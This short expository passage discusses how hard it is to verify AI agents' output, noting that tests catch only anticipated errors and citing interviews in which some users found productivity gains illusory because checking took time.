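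Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found that this was rare, and that most agents had no fast, automatic check on whether their output was correct. Even in programming, tests catch only the errors that somebody thought to test for. Some users find that checking takes more time than the agent saves. In Anthropic's interviews, 18% of people mentioned productivity gains that turned out to be illusory, and nearly all of them spoke from experience. Time spent checking was one of the causes.
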